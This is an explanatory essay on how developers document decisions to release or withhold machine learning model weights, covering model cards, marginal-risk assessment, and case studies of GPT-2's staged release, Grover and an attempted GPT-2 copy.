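# Documenting the decision to release or withhold a machine learning model

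## What a release record is and the questions it answers

A release record is any document, public or internal, that states what a developer decided about releasing a machine learning model, on what evidence, and why. The decision usually concerns the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets the weights by adjusting them as the model runs on many examples. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), or it can publish the weights. A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and modify it.

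### What publication permits

People who hold the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, with far less skill, money and computing than training a model from scratch takes. They can adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and they can run it on their own machines, so they do not have to send confidential data elsewhere. The developer can no longer see what they do or cut off their access. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that fine-tuning removes a model's built-in safeguards, and that whoever removes them can pass on the altered copy. Service-level safeguards, the filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers, do not apply to copies run elsewhere.

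Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, a public library of models, can delete its copy, which is a significant barrier to many casual misusers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere remain. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Corrections are just as hard to enforce. The host of a closed model can fix it for every user at once, while the developer of an open one can only post a new version and hope that people adopt it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional". A developer can still release a withheld model later, but a decision to release has to be right on the evidence available at the time.

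Someone who downloads a model may still be unable to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting machines is often easier, and smaller models run on a personal computer, so the cost of hardware offers only limited protection against amateurs. Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can also strip the safeguards once and republish the result for everyone else.

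### The documents that may carry a record

Developers rarely publish anything under the title "release record". The contents turn up, whole or in pieces, in documents that serve other purposes.

| Document | What it is | What a reader can learn about the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A short standard document published with a model: its uses, limits and test results | Intended and out-of-scope uses; seldom the reasons for releasing |
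| System card | An account of a whole product, including the filters and monitoring around the model | Safety tests, sometimes run with safeguards that downloaded weights lack |
| Technical report | A paper on how the developer built and tested the model | Data and computing used, hence what a copy might cost |
| Announcement | A blog post or statement on the day of release | The decision and the reasons given in public |
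| Internal memo | A note for the people who approve the release | Doubts, rejected options and who signed; outsiders rarely see it |
| Company-wide policy | Standing rules for all of a developer's models | The conditions a release must meet, but not how one model met them |

The model card is the most common of these. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a record of one or two pages. They were concerned about uneven performance. Researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, and the people using such systems had no written warning. The template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as demographic groups), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The closest it comes to covering misuse is a line for out-of-scope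 uses, which Mitchell and colleagues modelled partly on warning labels on food and toys. Because the card was designed to report uneven performance, it has no section for why the developer published the model or what alternatives they weighed.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. The safety sections often relied on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without describing any tests. Information is also scattered across inconsistently named sections. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names across 100 Hugging Face cards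 and the documentation of five leading models, including 97 for usage information alone.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recounts Meta's argument for system cards, which is that risk arises in the whole product, from data to model to application, so documenting the model alone is insufficient. The argument works well for a chatbot but less well for open weights, because a test run with the filters on doesn't cover the unfiltered model that an attacker with the weights will use.

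*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes company-wide policies as nested if-then commitments: if tests show a dangerous capability above a set threshold, the company applies a safeguard it named beforehand. Some policies also set a red line, a level of risk the developer has said it will not accept. In December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek also required an internal written record of the safety margin, the distance between a model's assessed risk and the red line, before it would open the weights of its most capable models, according to the journalist 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. By the next day, the policy document was gone from the company's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

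Developers also sometimes change their policies without disclosing it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of such edits to safety frameworks, describes a clause that once ruled out external release of a model at "high" risk. The later wording permits deployment if mitigations reduce the risk to moderate. A release record that cites a policy therefore needs to specify the version.

### What, when and to whom

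The decision involves more than whether to release a model. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), a paper about machine-made audio, video, images and text, splits it into what a developer releases, when, and to whom.

A developer can release a finished program, a trained model, source code, training data, a more or less detailed paper, or just an idea for a harmful use. The release can be immediate, set for a later date, reconsidered every couple of months, or tied to an outside event such as another group replicating the work. Staged release means publishing in steps, by model size or by group of users, with a review before each step. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model this way in 2019. The recipients can be the general public, organisations that have passed an audit, an informal circle of trusted research groups, or applicants the developer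 approves one by one. Giving the weights only to approved applicants is called gated access.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (use through a website or app), cloud or API access, downloadable, and fully open. Toward the open end, outside auditing gets easier and controlling misuse gets harder. But the scale combines timing with type of access, so GPT-2 fits at two levels, staged at first and downloadable today, as Solaiman acknowledges. Ovadya and Whittlestone's separate headings are more useful for a written record because they produce entries that are hard to misread, such as "the weights, to approved academics, after a review in six months."

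Solaiman also notes that gating downloads is unreliable because approved users can share the files, although it still raises a barrier. Some components of a system, such as evaluation results, mainly help outsiders analyse its risks, while Solaiman points out that others, such as training code and configuration settings, help them rebuild it. A developer that withholds the weights but publishes the training code is therefore still helping outsiders rebuild the system.

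### From a capability to a harm

Different kinds of publication help different wrongdoers. Ovadya and Whittlestone call software that people can use directly for harm a product hazard, which helps people with little skill or only a weak motive. Models, code and training data can be a data hazard, useful to people who have some technical ability but no high-quality researchers. An attention hazard is research that points people toward a harmful idea, such as using cloned voices for phishing. Public warnings about voice cloning may push telephone companies to make caller numbers harder to fake, but they also advertise the trick. A detailed release record can likewise both encourage defences and advertise misuse, so a developer has a legitimate reason to keep part of it internal.

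Ovadya and Whittlestone divide the path from hazard to harm into awareness, deployment and sustained use. Awareness depends on whether malicious actors know of a capability, believe it can help them, and can convince whoever controls the money. Deployment is the work of turning the capability into something usable. Sustained use depends on whether the return justifies the effort and whether the people involved can tell whether it does.

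Ovadya and Whittlestone list reproducibility under deployment and define it as how hard it is to reproduce a capability from the papers, models and code available. The other factors they list are the supply of skilled people, the ease of modifying a system, its fit with existing routines (a phone-scam operation can add a cloned voice without changing its strategy), and surrounding conditions such as how easily callers can fake a number. Reproduction cost measures reproducibility as the money, computing, data, skill and time another group would need to obtain an equivalent model without the release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million at early-2024 rental prices, excluding data and staff.

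A low reproduction cost weakens the case for withholding a model but does not settle it, because other obstacles to deployment remain. When Ovadya and Whittlestone wrote, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video, had existed for three years, and nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. The absence of past misuse doesn't prove much either, because a capability that nobody has misused may be years from deployment or may need only a convenient website. Once access has widened, it generally does not narrow again, which they call the access ratchet. Delaying release can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

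They looked to biosafety, information security and research ethics boards for ways to make such judgements consistently, and called for a release rubric, a set of guidelines for when to use each type of release, applied case by case. They set out the release options but did not write the rubric, leaving open which risks should lead to which option. Tse and colleagues offer a present-day version with three zones. Green allows full publication of the weights, yellow calls for staged, gated or API-only release, and red suspends release. A reviewer can record a definite zone, but choosing it remains what Tse and colleagues call a "holistic judgment".

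### Marginal risk

Misuse risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from people who deliberately use a model to cause it. By itself it is a poor guide to a release decision, since people can already do harm with search engines, photo editors and older models. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Its size depends heavily on what the release is compared with. The NTIA counts a risk of open weights as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, from other technology, and from weights already public.

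Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing it. One of their examples, sexualised images that people make of others without consent, shows how the steps build on each other.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is individuals and online groups who target acquaintances and public figures.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques.
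3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates takedowns between them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, non-experts can then use the result, and real incidents had occurred.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Acting against models tailored to this purpose, and against distribution of the images, is.
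6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Models already released will stay in use whatever safeguards later ones have, and abusers may move to smaller or encrypted platforms.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk in this case was considerable. They used the same steps to assess automated detection of software vulnerabilities and judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers. Zhang, writing in 2026, cites early expert polling that the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumption, a later reader can see which part of the assessment to revisit.

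Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven published misuse studies and found all but one, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, incomplete. Four studies, on spear-phishing, cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity, had no adequate evidence at the fourth step. The biosecurity study, for example, made no comparison with information widely available on the internet. Ovadya and Whittlestone's paper, which Kapoor and colleagues assessed as a study of voice-cloning scams, identified the threat and stated its assumptions clearly but hardly compared open models with closed ones or other tools. Kapoor and colleagues stress that such gaps do not make a study wrong, but do prevent it from showing an added risk. The gaps also prevent it from ruling one out. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues reported that most evaluations still did not compare models systematically against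 these baselines.

Even complete marginal analyses can mislead over a series of releases. Each may find only a small increase in risk over the previous model, but the increases can add up to a large and unacceptable risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk before measuring increments. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its own open model, accepts the point and advises developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

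### Three questions for any case

To answer the question "What could go wrong?", the developer records who might misuse the model, what they would do with it and what tests the developer ran for that misuse. Attackers can alter a model with open weights, so the relevant test is of the altered model. In worst-case fine-tuning, the developer retrains the model before release to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it.

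To judge what withholding a model would achieve, the developer has to estimate how long others would take to get an equivalent model anyway, and what defenders could do in that time. That time depends on the cost of reproducing the model and on what alternatives already exist.

Risk estimates alone cannot explain why a developer chose to release or withhold a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework has no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and that it leaves out the downsides of not releasing. The developer has to supply that reasoning itself, including which intermediate options it considered and why it rejected them.

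## GPT-2, 2019: a release decision recorded in stages

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and it could continue an opening line for several paragraphs in mostly coherent English. OpenAI made it in four sizes and published them one at a time over nine months, smallest first, with a public post at each step. In the posts, OpenAI described the misuse it feared and reported evidence as it came in. It also tried several options between full release and none. Some of its reasons became public only later, in interviews.

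The four models had 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, another word for weights. (The first two posts give slightly lower counts for the three smaller models, which OpenAI later restated.)

| 2019 | Released | Withheld | Evidence cited | What could change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M model, code for generating text, technical paper | The three larger models, training data, training code | Sample texts and benchmark scores | Nothing specific; a public discussion in six months |
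| May | 355M model, a large set of sample outputs, part of the training data | 774M and 1.5B models, except to partners | OpenAI's own comparison of misuse risk by size; others' ability to train similar models | Research on bias, detection and misuse |
| August | 774M model, a template agreement for sharing models | 1.5B model, except to partners | Cornell survey, detection tests, talks with groups that had copied GPT-2 | A partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774M model |
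| November | 1.5B model, a detector, a model card | No remaining model | Credibility scores by size, Middlebury study, detection tests, a search for misuse | Nothing; this was the last stage |

### February: a list of harms

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), said the company was holding back the larger models because people might use them to "generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It also listed benefits, including writing assistants and better translation.

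OpenAI's evidence was mostly sample texts, which it admitted it had chosen by hand. On familiar topics such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable text about half the time. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. The closest OpenAI came to testing misuse was fine-tuning a version on Amazon reviews, which could then write a review for a chosen product category and star rating. OpenAI reported no test of whether readers believed the text or whether software could detect it.

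OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model. It expected withholding the weights to limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It did not estimate how much time this would give or what a copy would cost. Two days after the announcement, Monarch (2019), in *Should I Open-Source My Model?*, argued that a developer should state this explicitly and drafted what OpenAI might have written: withholding would stop most lone trolls, but not a large and possibly state-sponsored team working from the paper. Monarch, who had worked on language technology and disaster response, also thought that OpenAI could have tested detection in a couple of days, so that people fighting fake news would know how hard their job was about to get.

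OpenAI wrote, "We are not sure that it is the right decision today," and called the decision an experiment that might serve as a case study. But it set no condition for releasing the rest.

### May: a plan and a list of factors

Three months later OpenAI published the 355M model and called its approach "staged release". MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance, and the February text supports that reading, since it promised further discussion but not further models. OpenAI now said the time between stages was for studying the models, discussing their implications and assessing the effects of each release.

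OpenAI listed the factors behind the decision:

- how easily various users could get coherent text from each size of model
- the part that humans play in producing the text
- how likely others were to replicate and publish the model, and when
- evidence of use in the wild, with experts' inferences about uses nobody could observe
- demonstrations such as the review generator
- demand for beneficial uses
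- advice from experts and other affected people

This is a useful checklist, but OpenAI reported its conclusions on only a few of the items. It judged that the 355M model had a higher misuse risk than the smallest model and a substantially lower risk than the largest. It also believed that many actors could already train a similar model. It did not rank the factors, and it remained uncertain about some of them. It also did not say how it had measured demand.

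OpenAI also found two ways to let outsiders work on the larger models without publishing them. First, it published roughly 250,000 sample texts for each of the four model sizes at each generation setting. Researchers could therefore study the full model's output, and try to detect it, six months before anyone could download the model. Second, it offered the two largest models to selected partners in AI and security research.

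### August: evidence for caution, and a larger model

By August OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University was studying how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon was studying the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how well detectors identified text generated by fine-tuned versions.

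Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had shown people GPT-2's articles and real ones from the *New York Times*. In one group of respondents, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for the real ones. To imitate a disinformation operation with a human editor, a person had generated the texts and periodically picked some to show. The 72% therefore measures the model and editor together, and unedited output would probably have scored lower. Respondents who found an article credible also did not necessarily change their minds because of it. OpenAI said that this result and similar research elsewhere made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

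The detection results supported the same conclusion. OpenAI thought that a deployed detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, but the methods it knew of reached only the low to mid 90s, and fine-tuning the language model lowered their accuracy further. An invented example shows why a detector has to be so accurate. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 posts by people, so about five flags in six are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one flag in ten is wrong.

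OpenAI released the 774M model in the same post. It also reported the more encouraging finding that coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Still, the other two findings were reasons for caution, and OpenAI did not explain in the post why it released the model despite them.

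In its post on the 774M model, OpenAI said for the first time what might stop the next release. It planned to release the full model in a few months, but a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change that. These conditions were more specific than anything in the earlier posts, but OpenAI didn't say how serious the findings or misuse would have to be.

### November: the full model

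OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November. It said publishing the weights would help people detect the model's output. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

The Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material. The resulting models could produce propaganda for each ideology, which showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2, but OpenAI reported nothing on whether the propaganda would persuade anyone or save a propagandist much work. The study was an early example of testing a model in the altered form that an attacker might use, which OpenAI did far more thoroughly with its open models in 2025. The researchers also found that detectors were not very accurate on this material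 but could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

This was the kind of partner finding that might have changed the plan, but it didn't. Because OpenAI had set no threshold in August, nobody outside the organization could check whether it had applied its own condition.

OpenAI had meanwhile built a detector by training two sizes of the existing language model RoBERTa to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. It detected about 95% of the GPT-2 text. Training it on text generated in several ways made it more reliable, but larger models' output was harder to classify. OpenAI said that 95% was too low for a detector working alone and that platforms would also need human judgement and data about where a text came from. It published the detector for researchers to build on, knowing that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

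Detection was still well short of the standard for a working detector that OpenAI had described in August. OpenAI had never made meeting that standard a condition of release, but a reader following the posts could easily have thought it had.

### The step from 6.72 to 6.91

In the November post, OpenAI reported a Cornell survey that asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that these results made it "more inclined to release" the full model, because the increase over the 774M model was small.

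This is marginal-risk reasoning. Anyone who wanted credible fake articles could already download the 774M model, and the full model added only 0.19 points to the credibility score. The argument holds for that one step if credibility is the only measure.

OpenAI had set the baseline itself by releasing the 774M model eleven weeks earlier. That release added 0.65 points over the 355M model, more than three times the increase from the final release, and the two together added 0.84 points. A large increase ought to count against release if a small one counts in favour, yet the August post contains no scores by size. A developer can make every stage of a release look harmless by dividing it into enough stages. The *International AI Safety Report* later described this as the "boiling frog" problem.

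A better model also helps a propagandist work faster, as well as produce more credible text. In May OpenAI had distinguished the model sizes by how easily they produced coherent text. An editor who discards nine drafts in ten may end up with articles as convincing as those of an editor who discards one in ten, but will spend far longer on them. If someone picked out the better samples for the November ratings, as for the August survey, the scores would hide much of that difference. The November post doesn't describe how the texts were chosen or give the number of respondents, a margin of error or a score for real articles on the same scale. Without a score for real articles, it's hard to know whether the scores levelled off because GPT-2 had nearly caught up with human journalists or because a ten-point rating is too blunt to separate the two larger models.

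OpenAI had a stronger argument for release than the one the record supports with a precise number. Other groups had by then published models of similar ability, so withholding the original achieved much less than it had in February. A senior OpenAI employee later confirmed in an interview that these models had contributed to the decision. In the November post, however, OpenAI mentioned larger public models only to explain that it was continuing with its plan regardless.

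### "No strong evidence of misuse"

OpenAI also reported that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The finding covers nine months for the smallest model, about six for the 355M model and eleven weeks for the 774M model. Only OpenAI and its partners had the full model, so a search for misuse in the wild could reveal little about it directly. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as outputs grew more reliable and coherent, which is a reason not to assume that the largest model would see as little misuse as the smaller ones.

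The significance of finding no evidence of misuse also depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice it. People who downloaded GPT-2 ran it on their own machines, where OpenAI could not see what they did with it. The model's text carried no label, and the best detector was not accurate enough to search social media on its own. OpenAI could fairly easily have seen plans discussed on public forums, but it probably would have missed a competent operation that mixed GPT-2's paragraphs with human writing. The finding is decent evidence that no wave of crude, conspicuous misuse followed the early releases. To support a stronger conclusion, a record would need to include where the developer looked, for how long, and what kinds of misuse the search would have caught.

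### What OpenAI employees said later

The fullest account of the reasoning inside the company is Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. Shevlane gave the interviewees pseudonyms and calls the senior OpenAI employee quoted above "Cameron".

According to Cameron, the decision grew out of staff playing with the model during 2018. They wondered whether they had built "deep fakes for text", and people told Cameron not to release it before that November's US midterm elections. Around the turn of the year, Cameron was generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit on a laptop in an airport and was startled by how good the output had become. Unselected samples posted to colleagues alarmed them too. This informal testing shaped the decision, but the February post contains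 little about it beyond the samples.

OpenAI also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron called withholding the model partly "a symbolic thing" and recalled the thinking as "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" The default in AI research was to publish everything. Cameron expected the first attempt to look like a joke, but thought the field had to start changing its habits then to be ready in five years, when those habits would matter. OpenAI had hinted at this motive in February by calling the decision an experiment, and in the interviews it is given as one of the reasons for withholding the model. If the decision was partly a rehearsal for more dangerous models, evidence that GPT-2 was fairly harmless is a much weaker objection to it than if the only aim had been to prevent misuse.

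In January 2019, Google researchers published a post about Transformer-XL, a related design, and listed generating "realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. Cameron and colleagues read it and assumed that Google would release such a system in the ordinary way, which would have made the capability available to everyone and deprived OpenAI of its chance to frame the debate. In its February post, OpenAI reduced this to a general remark that some researchers could reproduce the work. OpenAI had reason not to speculate publicly about a competitor, but it could have named Google in an internal record and estimated when Google might publish. That estimate would have mattered more to the decision than most of the benchmark scores.

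Shevlane also identifies a difficulty that OpenAI never discussed in its posts. To justify a staged release, a developer has to point to a capability that is dangerous and not yet widely available, which is hard because AI research mostly advances in small steps. One researcher mocked the announcement by noting that GPT-2 had improved a standard measure of word prediction by 0.8 points, "so it's dangerous now". GPT-2 differed most clearly from earlier models in its ability to generate long, coherent passages, and OpenAI concentrated on that. Language models can also help a government sort and search intercepted messages. But GPT-2 was at best slightly better at such work than BERT, a Google model that was already public, so withholding it to prevent this use would have achieved little. A record that focuses on new capabilities will leave out harms like these, even when they are serious.

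The record also depends on what a developer can control. Shevlane argues that the people designing these schemes tended to start from what they could practically restrict and then treat that as the source of the risk. OpenAI could hold back the weights while publishing the paper as usual, so the weights got most of the attention. It had also considered using licences against misuse. Another member of its policy team told Shevlane that one drawback was that nobody could enforce them everywhere, for example against authoritarian governments. In the licence published with GPT-2, OpenAI only asked people to use the model responsibly and label its output. The posts don't mention the option of using licences against misuse or its drawbacks, although a later developer weighing the same choice would want to know about them.

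The interviews also give a franker account of the quality of the evidence than OpenAI's public statements do. In April 2019, two months after the announcement, a colleague warned Cameron that "we are nowhere near where we need to be" in having enough research to make good decisions. The next month, OpenAI told the public that it was still uncertain about some variables.

Some of the interviews took place a year or more after the events, and people tend to remember their motives as tidier or nobler than they were. But Cameron's account fits the February text well, and parts of it, such as the worry about Google and the admission about copies, are unflattering to the company.

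Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. It delayed when a malicious actor could download a comparable model by about four to seven months. It also had some effect as a precedent. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, trained a similar model and released only a small version out of respect for OpenAI's policy, even though it thought the fake-news risk was overstated. In early 2020 Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter model, a decision Cameron attributed to concern about text generation. Shevlane could not interview the researchers on several such projects, so their reasons are less certain.

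### Criticism of the February decision

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published the most detailed early criticism within weeks of the announcement. It left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected to how OpenAI had handled the decision. OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of general risks, without a rigorous risk assessment. It had also given journalists access before researchers, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed while independent experts could not check the model's capabilities. The EFF wanted academics to have the full model and developers to consult widely on such decisions instead of making them alone.

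The EFF also criticized OpenAI for describing the decision as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, that means keeping a flaw secret until the company responsible has fixed it. Nobody could issue a fix for believable fake news, and OpenAI had given no date for publishing the rest. The EFF argued that waiting might even make things worse, because powerful institutions would build their own versions while the public learned little about the danger.

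OpenAI responded mostly through its later actions. The May plan offered a path towards full release, the partnerships brought in outside researchers, and the August and November posts contained the kind of evidence that the EFF had found missing. By November the model was public, which resolved the complaint about a missing date. OpenAI conceded less on access for researchers, since it chose the partners and approved their projects. One of its policy staff told Shevlane that AI researchers could help a great deal with detecting text but knew little about how someone might use it to topple a government, so the company was consulting disinformation experts. That is a better reason for including social scientists than for having only four partners. Some of the researchers who later built their own versions had first sought access to OpenAI's.

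The partners' dependence on OpenAI is a further problem for anyone relying on their findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, which would give outside auditors less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

Other critics thought the whole episode was publicity. AI researchers complained on Twitter that OpenAI was using the press to promote its language model, and onlookers noticed that the company was raising capital at the time. According to Shevlane, the charge was hard to avoid because a powerful new capability is grounds for both alarm and scientific credit, so a laboratory that warns about its own model is also boasting about it. The interviews suggest that staff were sincerely worried, and make clear that OpenAI wanted attention because it was trying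 to start a debate well beyond AI research. Neither fact rules out a commercial motive. If OpenAI had reported a survey or a detection test in February, sceptics would at least have had something to check besides the company's sincerity.

OpenAI also had outside defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that comparisons with Photoshop missed the point, because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Despite the criticism, Monarch also thought OpenAI was right to make an informed decision instead of following the custom of full release.

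A leak can cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman, who had co-written OpenAI's August and November 2019 posts, concluded that a staged release needs protection against leaks, and noted that serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

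### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, tried to develop general practices from the experience. In March 2019 it hosted a dinner with OpenAI at which researchers and managers discussed whether corporate laboratories should check for malicious uses before publishing, but they did not agree. The Partnership then drafted questions for researchers to ask themselves, such as why they might regret the publication a year later.

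Salesforce, a software company, used the questions that September before releasing CTRL, a text generator slightly larger than GPT-2. It published the questions alongside the model but kept its answers confidential. Outsiders could therefore see that it had followed a process but could not judge its reasoning. Its paper described the consultation as a way to bring in values from across society. A Partnership employee told Shevlane that only Partnership staff had taken part, and that they had not recommended release.

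Partnership on AI's white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) names the staged release of GPT-2 as one of the pilots it drew on. It makes six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work and make it normal to discuss its consequences. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier and commend staff who identify bad ones. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

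The first recommendation is the most relevant to release records. Under it, researchers would report three things: what the work contributes and why they did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computing it used. OpenAI's February post covered the first two well. It described GPT-2 as a scaled-up version of an earlier model and listed good and bad uses side by side. It gave the size of the model and of its training data, but not the amount of computing used, which an outsider would need to know to estimate the cost of making a copy.

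The Partnership on AI wrote its recommendations mainly for research papers, and none of the three items covers the choice between ways of releasing a model. A team could report all three and still not explain why it published the weights instead of sharing them with partners, or what finding would have made it wait. In the white paper, the Partnership lists sorting research by risk level and creating advisory bodies as future work, and warns that such measures can create a false sense of security.

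## Grover, OpenGPT-2 and EleutherAI: recording what a copy would cost

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it gave no estimate of what a copy would cost, but other groups soon supplied figures. A university team said its own model of the same size cost $35,000, and two master's students valued the computing for a GPT-2 copy at $50,000. An undergraduate tried to copy GPT-2 for less than €1,000. Most groups that discussed the cost treated the low price as a reason to publish, but the undergraduate eventually decided not to.

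### Grover: shared with researchers first

Grover is a language model that writes news articles from a headline, a date and a website to imitate. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built it to study machine-written disinformation before it became common, and described it in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019). They trained the largest version, which has 1.5 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-2, on 120 gigabytes of news. When Grover rewrote propaganda articles, their average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

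The Grover team published the smaller versions and gave the largest, Grover-Mega, to more than 30 research teams that had applied for it. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers explained that the team released the model because it could do only limited harm for the time being, others could easily replicate it, and researchers needed the weights to work on defences.

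Zellers and colleagues had calculated that the training run cost $25,000 and the data another $10,000. In the essay, Zellers used the $35,000 total to argue that a serious adversary could afford to train a larger model and so probably wouldn't bother with Grover's weights. This argument is persuasive about a government propaganda office, but much less so about someone who would download a free model but never spend $35,000 on one. For people like that, the essay's better argument is that Grover still needed a lot of human direction and that software could detect its output. But detection protects readers only if someone runs the detector, and the raters had trusted Grover's propaganda more than the original.

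The team had better evidence that defenders needed the weights. In a test with equal numbers of human and Grover-Mega articles, a detector built from Grover-Mega was right 92% of the time, compared with 81% for one built from the next size down and 73% for the best one built from another developer's model. Withholding Grover-Mega from everyone would have lowered defenders' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. A release record should include an estimate like this, because withholding a model also has drawbacks.

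Gated access gave researchers this benefit without a public release, but Zellers found the vetting slow and was uneasy that the team had made up the rules on its own. On 17 September 2019 the team let anyone download Grover-Mega, reasoning that several months had passed and others had since released large models.

### Two copies of GPT-2

On 6 June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, published a long essay announcing a copy of the full GPT-2. Leahy planned to release it on 1 July unless someone offered a convincing reason not to. In a technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy reported working about 200 hours and spending €600 to €800. Google had lent the expensive hardware, a cluster of 512 TPU v3 cores (processors designed for machine learning), through a free research programme that required no formal qualifications.

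A week later Leahy decided against publishing. An hour's discussion with OpenAI staff did not settle the matter, but a later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, did. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), Leahy stood by most of the original arguments about GPT-2 itself, but had come to think that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns.

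The copy also turned out to be poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. GPT-2 scored 18.67 and the copy 43.79 on Wikipedia articles, and on a test of guessing the last word of a passage GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy 109.47. Leahy doubted that the copy was as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public, though someone might have used it as a starting point for a better one. Leahy had announced the copy before properly evaluating the finished model, so anyone who took the announcement as proof that a full copy existed was mistaken.

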